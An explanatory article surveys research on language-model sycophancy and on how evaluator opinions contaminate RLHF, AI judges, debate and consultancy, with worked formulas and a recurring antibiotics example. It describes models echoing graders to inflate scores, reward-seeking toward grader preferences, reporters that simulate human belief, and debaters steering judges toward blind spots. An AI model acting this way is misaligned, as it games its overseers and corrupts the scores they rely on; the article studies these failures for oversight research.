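# Models agreeing with their evaluators and the contamination of AI-assisted oversight

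## How opinions pass between a model and its evaluator

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, owe much of their behaviour to judgements of their own answers. An evaluator, which can be a person or another AI system, scores the answers, and developers use the scores to train the model, test it, or both. This method assumes that the evaluator's judgement is a separate check on the answer, but the assumption can fail in two ways. A model that can see, infer or learn what its evaluator thinks can score well by agreeing. Score inflation is the part of the score that comes from agreement rather than quality. Conversely, an evaluator who has already read an AI's verdict may adopt it, so the second opinion adds little to the first. Contamination is the loss of independence in both cases.

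In a hypothetical case, a rater (a human evaluator) asks a chatbot whether a ten-month-old baby with a cold should have antibiotics. The chatbot gives two answers. One explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The other recommends a course of antibiotics to shorten the illness. The rater has to pick the better answer but wrongly believes that antibiotics shorten colds.

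### From answer to score

Developers sometimes ask people to write good answers for the model to imitate, but much of the work is now rating answers instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, explains that judging an answer is easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and that comparing two answers provides information that a single demonstration lacks. The rater in the invented case picks the antibiotics answer in good faith.

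People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices to predict which of two outputs a rater would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The procedure does not distinguish a preference for true answers from a preference for answers the raters already believed. If enough raters share the mistake about antibiotics, the reward model will learn to favour it. Shah and colleagues suggest that egocentric bias, people's tendency to treat their own views as the norm, might explain why raters endorse answers that match their beliefs. They describe a similar problem with length. Reward models favour longer answers, possibly because raters were rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer.

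An AI judge, meaning a language model instructed to score or compare outputs, can take the rater's place. It has leanings from its training and is also exposed to any opinions in its prompt. "Grader" is the wider term for any automated process that scores outputs, whether a reward model, an AI judge or a program that runs tests. When a program can check an answer outright, there is no opinion to agree with, but no program can check advice about a sick baby that way.

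AI assistants help raters judge outputs that are too long or too difficult to judge alone, for instance by writing critiques that point out possible mistakes. This is one form of scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Shah and colleagues call it amplified oversight, and say the feedback should be as good as what a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them.

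Debate is the best-known proposal of this kind. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, so the rater with the mistaken belief would hear about viruses from a system that wins by making the point well. The judge has to follow the exchange but does not need to know medicine. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which Shah and colleagues treat as an open question. One known difficulty is that an argument can have so many steps that neither debater can find the false one.

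In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The consultant had often obscured the relevant evidence. Requiring the consultant to defend wrong answers handicaps consultancy, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the two methods without forcing anyone to argue for a falsehood. Even without that requirement, the evaluator in consultancy hears only one AI's view.

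### Four routes to agreement

The simplest way for an evaluator's opinion to reach a model is through the prompt. A rater might add "I'm fairly sure antibiotics would clear this up faster" to a question. If the model then recommends antibiotics when it would otherwise have advised against them, it is echoing, which means giving the answer it infers the evaluator holds. Experimenters like this method because they can compare answers to the same question with and without the added sentence. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call this design belief injection and list it alongside rebuttal designs, in which the user objects to an answer without offering new facts. Most such experiments concern a user's opinion, and a user is an evaluator only when they also score the reply.

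The rater may instead leave the belief unstated, and the model can infer it from, for example, an earlier complaint about doctors who never prescribe anything. Ye and colleagues call this an "identity cue" and distinguish it from belief injection, because the model has to infer which answer the person would like. Models are fairly good at such inferences. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models to describe participants' personality and politics from past conversations, and participants judged the descriptions mostly accurate. The models did better on personality, and declined far more often to guess at politics. Models can also act on what they infer. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers put remarks by fictional personas into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions without naming anyone's political side, and ChatGPT's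 answers matched the politics the remarks implied. Both studies are about users and mostly about politics, so they show that models can pick up unstated views, but not how often they pick up an evaluator's view this way in training.

A model can also pick up a grader's opinions during training and follow them when nothing in the conversation hints at them. For example, if answers that recommend antibiotics score slightly better over many rounds of training, the model may drift toward recommending them to everybody. This might be only a habit, or it might be reward-seeking, in which the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports signs of reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Over the course of its reinforcement learning, o3 increasingly favoured grader preferences on coding tests, while its response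 to preferences unrelated to a grader changed comparatively little.

Models may, however, learn to agree before any grader rates their answers. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 88.7% of whom thought preference learning such as RLHF was the main cause of sycophancy. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained on human ratings. That finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models, so whether sycophancy begins before preference learning is unsettled.

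In the last route, opinions pass from an AI to the rater, who reads an AI assistant's verdict on the two answers before scoring them. If the assistant explains about viruses, the rater may drop the mistaken belief and score better. But suppose the answer that is right about antibiotics also recommends honey for the baby's cough, which is unsafe before the age of one, and the assistant overlooks it. A rater who would have caught this alone may now miss it. This is called over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong advice when the rater would have done better without it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that raters with AI help corrected fewer of the model's errors than raters without it, in comparisons they describe as observational. Even when the assistant is right, a rater who repeats its verdict gives a correct score but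 doesn't add a second check.

| Route | Who sees whose view | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | The model sees the rater's view | The rater writes that antibiotics would help |
| Inferred from context | The model sees clues to the rater's view | The rater has complained about doctors who won't prescribe |
| Learned over training | The model sees only scores, which carry the grader's taste | Answers recommending antibiotics have scored well before |
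| AI verdict read first | The rater sees the AI's view | The assistant has overlooked the honey |

The routes can also combine. If raters adopt an assistant's opinions and a reward model then learns from their ratings, those opinions end up in the next model as though the raters had formed them independently.

### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for many different kinds of agreeableness in models. Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or panders to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a checkable error, and only one covered quiet deference to a user's supposed competence or status. A model's ranking can depend on which behavior a benchmark measures. SycEval, which measures giving in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's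 Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in advice, ranks it the least.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a tighter rule with three conditions, all of them necessary:

1. There is a cue. The user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or self-image.
2. The response shifts toward the cue, either by agreeing openly or by carrying on as if the premise were true.
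3. The shift degrades the response. It becomes less accurate, or less independent and careful as a piece of judgement.

They list six kinds of degradation: weaker factual grounding, an unexamined premise, unwarranted certainty, lost independence or consistency, a missing correction, and the omission of relevant alternatives. A response can therefore be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. For example, if the rater mentions the belief about antibiotics and the chatbot replies that this is well worth raising with the doctor, every word may be defensible, but the chatbot has failed to mention that colds are viral. If a model recommends antibiotics to someone who has given no hint of an opinion, it has made a mistake, but that mistake is not sycophancy under the rule.

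Li and colleagues tested the rule on 48 synthetic conversations with three annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper. Agreement on the final label was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was highest on degradation, at 0.72, and lowest on the cue, at 0.46, even though pairs of annotators gave the same answer about the cue 80.6% of the time. Alpha is probably low there because most of the conversations seem to contain a cue, so annotators would often agree by chance. The trial is small, and Li and colleagues claim only that people can apply the rule.

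The rule applies well to a view that the rater states or reveals in conversation. It applies less well to a grader's taste, because a model that learned the taste in training can act on it without a cue. It does not cover a rater who adopts an AI's verdict, because there the person is the one deferring. "Contamination" is the better word for all three cases together.

### Where legitimate adaptation begins

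A chatbot can answer a worried parent in short, plain sentences and a pharmacist in technical ones without making either answer worse. Li and colleagues exclude tone, warmth and style from the second condition for this reason. Ye and colleagues surveyed researchers, who mostly felt the same. On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), they rated mirroring a user's communication style at −0.27 on average. They rated abandoning a correct answer after pushback at 2.13, the highest average of 24 behaviours. Individual researchers' ratings differed a good deal.

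Changing an answer because someone knows better is harder to classify. Suppose the person asking is a paediatrician who reports a test result showing that the baby has a bacterial infection as well as the cold. The model should revise its advice. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that such a revision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves right, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can be true. The surveyed researchers seem to have been torn over the second possibility. On average, they rated moving from a wrong answer to a right one after pushback at −0.14, almost exactly neutral, which makes some sense if pushback alone is no reason to change an answer.

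Experimenters can distinguish yielding to pressure from responding to evidence by varying what the model is shown. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares three conditions. In the first, the user only names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the second, a reference note provides real evidence, and in the third, the user presents the same evidence as their own claim. A model with good judgement should hold firm in the first condition and update in the other two, regardless of who supplies the evidence.

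*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) puts the idea formally. Let π be the model's distribution over answers, Q the question, C the evidence in the prompt and P an assertion of authority. The model is pressure-independent if

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q),

that is, if adding the assertion leaves its answers unchanged. It must also be responsive to evidence, and the paper calls a model sycophantic if it fails on either count. This seems too broad, because a model that ignored all evidence and never changed its mind would qualify. The equation is also too strict for cases where the assertion carries information. A paediatrician's word about a baby is worth something even without the test result. Ye and colleagues describe a definition by Katherine Atwell and colleagues that allows for this, counting as sycophancy only the movement beyond what a rational agent would make on the same evidence.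 The price is that someone has to decide what a rational agent would do.

The two kinds of movement are hard to distinguish in practice. Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer, and varied who made the claim. When the user made it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When it came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus looks far less sycophantic from the first comparison, but on half the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right, so some of Opus's resistance was a failure to accept correct answers.

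The same researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both versions. Wanting the user's approval therefore does not seem to be necessary for the effect. But in both versions the researchers also told the model that only factual correctness counted toward the score, so the experiment does not show what a model does when it expects the grader to share the user's mistake.

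## Why training on an evaluator's verdicts can reward agreement

An evaluator's scores can distinguish two models only where the evaluator can tell their answers apart. If one model reports what it has worked out and another reports what the evaluator would conclude, they earn the same reward wherever the evaluator is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

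### Reporting the truth or simulating the human

Their example is a hypothetical AI called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries them out. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. But tampering with the camera can also produce a video of the diamond on its pedestal. In that case, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

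People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are confident of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing only the video and the actions. When a theft is undetectable on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Their answers are identical on the training scenes, so training does not favor either one. Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear which reporter would emerge, and regard that as reason enough to worry.

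Human mistakes favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong. The direct translator loses marks on those 20, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets full marks. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside because they want to show that the problem remains even with flawless labels, but it is the usual case for a chatbot trained on ordinary raters' judgments.

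The mistakes have to be predictable for this to work. If the 20 wrong labels came from people clicking the wrong button at random, no model could predict which scenes would be mislabeled. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) likewise expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. The raters' mistake about antibiotics is systematic in this sense.

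The argument assumes that the predictor knows things people cannot see and that the reporter can imitate human inference. Christiano and colleagues analyse a case in which the predictor stores its knowledge in a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and people reason with a different Bayes net. They also assume that each variable in the human network is some function of the predictor's variables, so that an honest translation exists. They admit that real models are messier, but doubt that the mess would make honesty easier to train. Because their method is to look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, the argument shows that human simulation could happen, but not how often it would.

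Rewarding answers that are sensitive to the predictor's internal state does not guarantee a direct translator, even though a human simulator ignores much of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary with the state but do not report the predictor's information about the situation.

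### When preference training amplifies agreement

Which way training pushes a model depends on the rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition for a model to become more likely to endorse a false belief that a user states or implies. For a prompt x and a response y, let A equal 1 if the response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score. RLHF looks for a model that earns high reward without straying too far from the base model it started from. In the idealised case the result is

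π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z.

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y, β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response becomes more or less likely according to its reward. Agreement with the false belief therefore increases on a prompt if and only if

Cov(A, exp(β r)) > 0,

where the covariance is taken over the base model's own responses. In words, responses that endorse the belief must get more weight from the reward, on average, than responses that correct it. When β is small, it is enough to compare average rewards:

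E[r | A = 1] > E[r | A = 0].

Suppose a base model endorses a parent's belief about antibiotics 40% of the time, and the reward model gives every endorsement 1 point and every correction 0. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of endorsements by about 2.72, and their share rises from 40% to 64%. If the base model endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise the share to just under 3%. In this theory, if a model is already confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks, training has little agreement to amplify.

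Comparing average rewards can mislead when training is strong. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 5. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so a developer who checked only averages would expect the share of endorsements to fall. At β = 0.1 it does fall slightly, from 40% to 39%. At β = 1 it rises from 40% to 79%, because the exponential gives the charming responses far more weight.

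Developers usually fit reward models under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the log-odds of a rater preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Shapira and colleagues study pairs in which one response endorses the user's belief and the other corrects it. They measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds of preferring the endorsement. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, endorsements receive a higher average reward if and only if this bias is positive. If the choices follow it only roughly, the bias must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

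The learned reward can favour correction on average even when most raters prefer endorsement in most mixed pairs. Suppose there are ten equally common mixed pairs. In nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the endorsement, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine, so the average log-odds of preferring endorsement are about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

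Raters who know a belief is false might still favour endorsing it because that seems kinder to the user. Raters might also favour endorsement because they share the belief, as in the antibiotics case. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. They conjecture, but did not test, that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, and that using separate raters would weaken it.

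They measured how often reward models score endorsement of a user's mistaken belief above correction. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrections did on the rest. They then used best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N produced more sycophancy on prompts where endorsements had scored higher and less on the others, which supports the theory's main prediction. The 128 responses came from a model instructed to agree or correct, so the reward gaps might differ among responses it would give without those instructions.

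Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that endorse them. In the example where endorsements score 1 and corrections 0, the penalty is 1 point. To apply it, the developer must be able to detect endorsement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Neither is possible when raters and developers share the mistake. Even a perfect penalty only keeps agreement at the base model's level.

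Preference training can also produce sycophancy without biased choices between endorsement and correction. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They challenged the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it, although they found no examples of this behaviour in the training pairs. In about half of those pairs, a larger, more sycophantic model had written the preferred response and a smaller, less sycophantic one had written the rejected response. When they trained on only this kind of pair, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped which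 response was preferred, it fell to 0.6%.

This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can score every response separately. Real networks generalise, and can learn a trait from many small differences between two writers. A developer could therefore remove every visibly biased choice from the data and still train a more sycophantic model.

### How echoing inflates a score

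The covariance formula holds for any feature of a response, including whether it agrees with the evaluator's view. If the evaluator rewards only agreement, training will increase agreement on every question where the base model agrees only some of the time.

Take questions with two possible answers, one of them right. The evaluator's view is right with probability q, and the model's own answer is right with probability a, independently of the evaluator. On a share s of the questions, chosen without regard to difficulty, the model echoes the evaluator's view. On the rest it gives its own answer. The evaluator marks an answer correct when it matches their view, which happens on every echoed question. On the others it happens when both are right or both are wrong, so

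measured score = s + (1 − s)[aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)],

true accuracy = sq + (1 − s)a.

Suppose the evaluator is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. Without echoing, the model's score is 0.62, because the two are both right on 0.56 of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 0.06. If the model echoes the evaluator on half of the questions, its score rises to 0.81 while its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Score inflation accounts for 0.19 of the new score.

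Without echoing, the score errs in the other direction and understates accuracy. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time marks down many correct answers, so an honest model with 80% accuracy scores only 0.62. A perfect model that never echoed would score 0.70, while the model that echoes half the time and gets a quarter of its answers wrong scores 0.81, so choosing by score would favor the worse model.

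A model can also raise its score more easily by echoing than by learning more. If the honest model improved its accuracy from 80% to 90%, its score would rise only from 0.62 to 0.66. Echoing on about a tenth of the questions would raise its score by the same amount and lower its accuracy by about one point. With these numbers, more echoing always means a higher score, and a model that echoes every time scores 1.00 while being right 70% of the time.

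Echoing lowers accuracy only if the evaluator is less reliable than the model. If the evaluator were right 90% of the time, echoing on half the questions would raise the model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, and its score from 0.74 to 0.87. Deferring to a better-informed evaluator is sensible, and a developer may want it. Echoing is harmful when the model knows more than the evaluator, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

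The calculation assumes that the model always identifies the evaluator's view correctly on the questions where it echoes that view. A model that has to guess the view gains from echoing only if it guesses right more than 62% of the time, since its own answer would match the evaluator's that often anyway. The calculation also assumes that the model echoes equally often on easy and hard questions. A model that echoed only when its own answer had a 50% chance of being right would become more accurate, because the evaluator is right 70% of the time. The calculation leaves out that real evaluators also reward clarity and good arguments, and sometimes change their minds after reading an answer. A developer would still need to estimate s from data, for example by comparing the model's answers with and without access to the evaluator's view.

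### What an echoing adviser's agreement is worth

The same arithmetic applies when a rater consults an AI assistant. A rater is 70% sure of an answer and asks an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. The adviser agrees. If the rater is right, the adviser had an 80% chance of agreeing, and if the rater is wrong, a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the rater's confidence should become

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

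Now suppose the adviser can see the rater's answer and echoes it half the time. Its chance of agreeing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the rater is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the rater is wrong. The rater's confidence should then be

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78.

When an adviser always echoes the rater, its agreement leaves the rater's chance of being right at 70%. If the adviser echoes only some of the time and the rater doesn't know it, the rater would feel 90% sure after an agreement but be right 78% of the time. In every 100 agreements, the rater would be wrong about 12 more times than expected.

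An adviser's disagreement is equally informative whether it echoes the rater half the time or never. In both cases, a rater who hears disagreement should drop from 70% confidence to about 37%, because an echoing adviser disagrees only when it gives its own opinion. The adviser that echoes half the time disagrees half as often, on 19% of questions instead of 38%. Raters who suspect an assistant of echoing should therefore pay close attention to its objections and give less weight to its approval.

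The examples so far assume that the rater and the adviser make independent errors, which is unlikely in practice. They may have read the same misleading sources, or the adviser may have learned from raters with similar beliefs. Suppose the rater is still right 70% of the time and the adviser 80%, but both are right on 63% of questions instead of the 56% that independence implies. They are then both wrong on 13% instead of 6%. The next table shows the effect on both examples.

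| | Independent errors, no echoing | Independent errors, half echoed | Shared errors, no echoing | Shared errors, half echoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's measured score | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Model's true accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chance the rater is right, given agreement | 90% | 78% | 83% | 76% |

Shared errors raise the honest model's score without making it more accurate, because the evaluator marks more of its mistakes as correct. They also reduce what the model can gain by echoing, from 0.19 to 0.12, because it would have agreed more often anyway. For the rater, agreement becomes weaker evidence even if the adviser never echoes. In the extreme case, the adviser is right whenever the rater is and also on a third of the questions the rater gets wrong. Its agreement then justifies 78% confidence, the same as agreement from an otherwise independent adviser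 who echoes half the time.

A high rate of agreement therefore does not show why a model agrees with its evaluator. A score of 0.76 could come from an honest model that shares some of the evaluator's errors, or from a model whose own errors are independent but which echoes the evaluator's view on 37% of questions. Hiding the evaluator's view from the model would stop the echoing but leave the shared errors in place.

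### Paying an AI to argue for what the judge believes

In debate and consultancy the AI tries to persuade a judge, which could in principle stop the reward from depending on the judge's existing opinion. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) ask whether each method rewards an AI more for arguing for the truth. Earlier experiments had mostly measured how accurate the judge became. Sudhir and colleagues object that a method can score well on this measure without providing any oversight. In a protocol they call OpenTrust, the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time in their sample of school mathematics problems, so an OpenTrust judge would be highly accurate even though the AI would have received the same reward for lying.

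Their alternative is the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it. To find p(false), the experimenters run the protocol again with the AI arguing for the false answer, and record the probability the judge gives that answer. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, and the AI does better by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero.

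In another protocol, NaiveJudge, the judge reports a probability without reading the AI's argument, so the AI's score depends only on how strongly the judge already believed the answer the AI defends. Suppose the judge assigns a 30% probability to antibiotics not helping a cold and 70% to them helping. The ASD is log 0.3 − log 0.7 ≈ −0.85, so the AI scores better by recommending antibiotics. Sudhir and colleagues liken this protocol to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce people's answers. The same incentive favours the human simulator when people make mistakes.

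Letting the rater read an argument helps only if it moves them far enough. Suppose a good case against antibiotics raises the rater's belief in the right answer from 30% to 60%, while a good case for antibiotics raises their belief in the wrong one from 70% to 85%. The honest argument has changed the rater's mind, but the ASD is log 0.6 − log 0.85 ≈ −0.35, so the AI still scores higher by telling the rater what they already thought. In a debate where equally able debaters present their arguments at the same time, the rater hears both cases whichever side an AI is on. If the rater ends up 60% sure of the right answer, the ASD is log 0.6 − log 0.4 ≈ 0.41, and the AI scores higher by being honest. Debate has this advantage only when the rater ends up thinking the right answer is more likely than the wrong one.

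Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. A single argument without questions, their stand-in for RLHF, did no better than NaiveJudge. Consultancy did worse than both, apparently because conversing with the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. The models are old, the problems have clear answers, and the "dishonest" AIs were following instructions to argue for wrong answers. The ranking may not carry over to stronger models or harder questions, but the objection to judging a method by accuracy alone does not depend on it.

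### Systematic errors and juries

Debate rewards honesty only to the extent that the judge can recognise the better case, and a capable debater may learn where the judge cannot. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists biased judges, and debaters who find a "bug" in the human judge, among the obstacles to realistic debate. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, treats this as debate's central weakness in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), because debaters can steer the argument toward a judge's blind spots when the judge's errors are systematic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fuller analysis to a paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, who call the problem judge hacking and conclude that it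 could let dishonest debaters win.

The risk is easiest to see in recursive debate, which breaks a large question into smaller claims until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes this as a tree with human judgements at the ends of the branches. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of the small claims. If the debate ended on a random claim, the judge would rarely be wrong. But if a dishonest debater can choose among 20 branches, and the judge's errors fall on them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one branch ends in a claim the judge gets wrong. A debater who has learned the judge's habits can steer the debate to that claim, so the judge's average accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the claims a debater can reach.

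A debater can go beyond echoing an evaluator's existing mistakes by steering the evaluator to a question they are likely to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues mention one defence, which is to let debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong, but this requires knowing those types in advance.

Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. The classic argument for juries comes from Condorcet, who assumed that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Seven independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 87% of the time. On a question where a common bias cuts each juror's accuracy to 40%, the same seven are right only 29% of the time, and a bigger jury would do worse. Voudouris accepts that juries help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, and can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.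 Spiekermann likewise writes in *Jury theorems* that the idea of very large groups becoming infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications. A debater who steers toward blind spots the jurors share would be choosing the questions on which a jury performs worst.

AI judges seem especially likely to share blind spots, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the small gains from adding AI jurors to correlated errors. Carro and colleagues tested several of the jury predictions with AI judges, some of them prompted to start from a false belief. Expanding panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical models went from 51% to 48%, a drop small enough to be chance. The mixed panels combined different models with different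 personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. The debaters had to defend assigned statements, which gave them little room to steer toward a blind spot.

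## What preference data show about raters and reward models

The theory of amplification does not settle whether real raters and reward models favour answers that endorse false beliefs. That has to be measured, and the evidence looks different now than it did in 2023.

### Which answers raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two chatbot responses. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or more empathetic. Two of the questions asked which response agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a logistic regression:

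P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢ φᵢ).

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature mattered to raters, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about the same share as a large reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, no single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose a response by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

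Strong training can magnify even a 6-point bias. A 56% choice rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.24. If a reward model scored every endorsement 0.24 above every correction, then under the amplification formula a model that endorses a belief 40% of the time would endorse it 46% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 5.

The regression does not show that raters rewarded agreement with mistakes. GPT-4's questions covered preferences as well as beliefs, so a response that respected a user's request for vegetarian recipes could count as a match. The regression controls for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, and it cannot separate agreement from traits that nobody labelled. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by leaving out features one at a time, but this tests only the features they had labelled. Agreement also seems to be linked to other traits in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution*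 (2026) describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward length also came to exploit its bias toward sycophancy, and vice versa.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addressed the biggest gap by separating claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. An AI grader labelled the validity of each user's claim and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority label of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items. The study applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts) and Community Alignment (which has annotators from five countries). The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response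 was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

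Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. With ties excluded, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, because the gaps are often largest where agreeing is appropriate. In the 2023 result, which came from HH-RLHF, some of the weight on matching a user's beliefs therefore probably reflects raters who liked agreement with users who were right.

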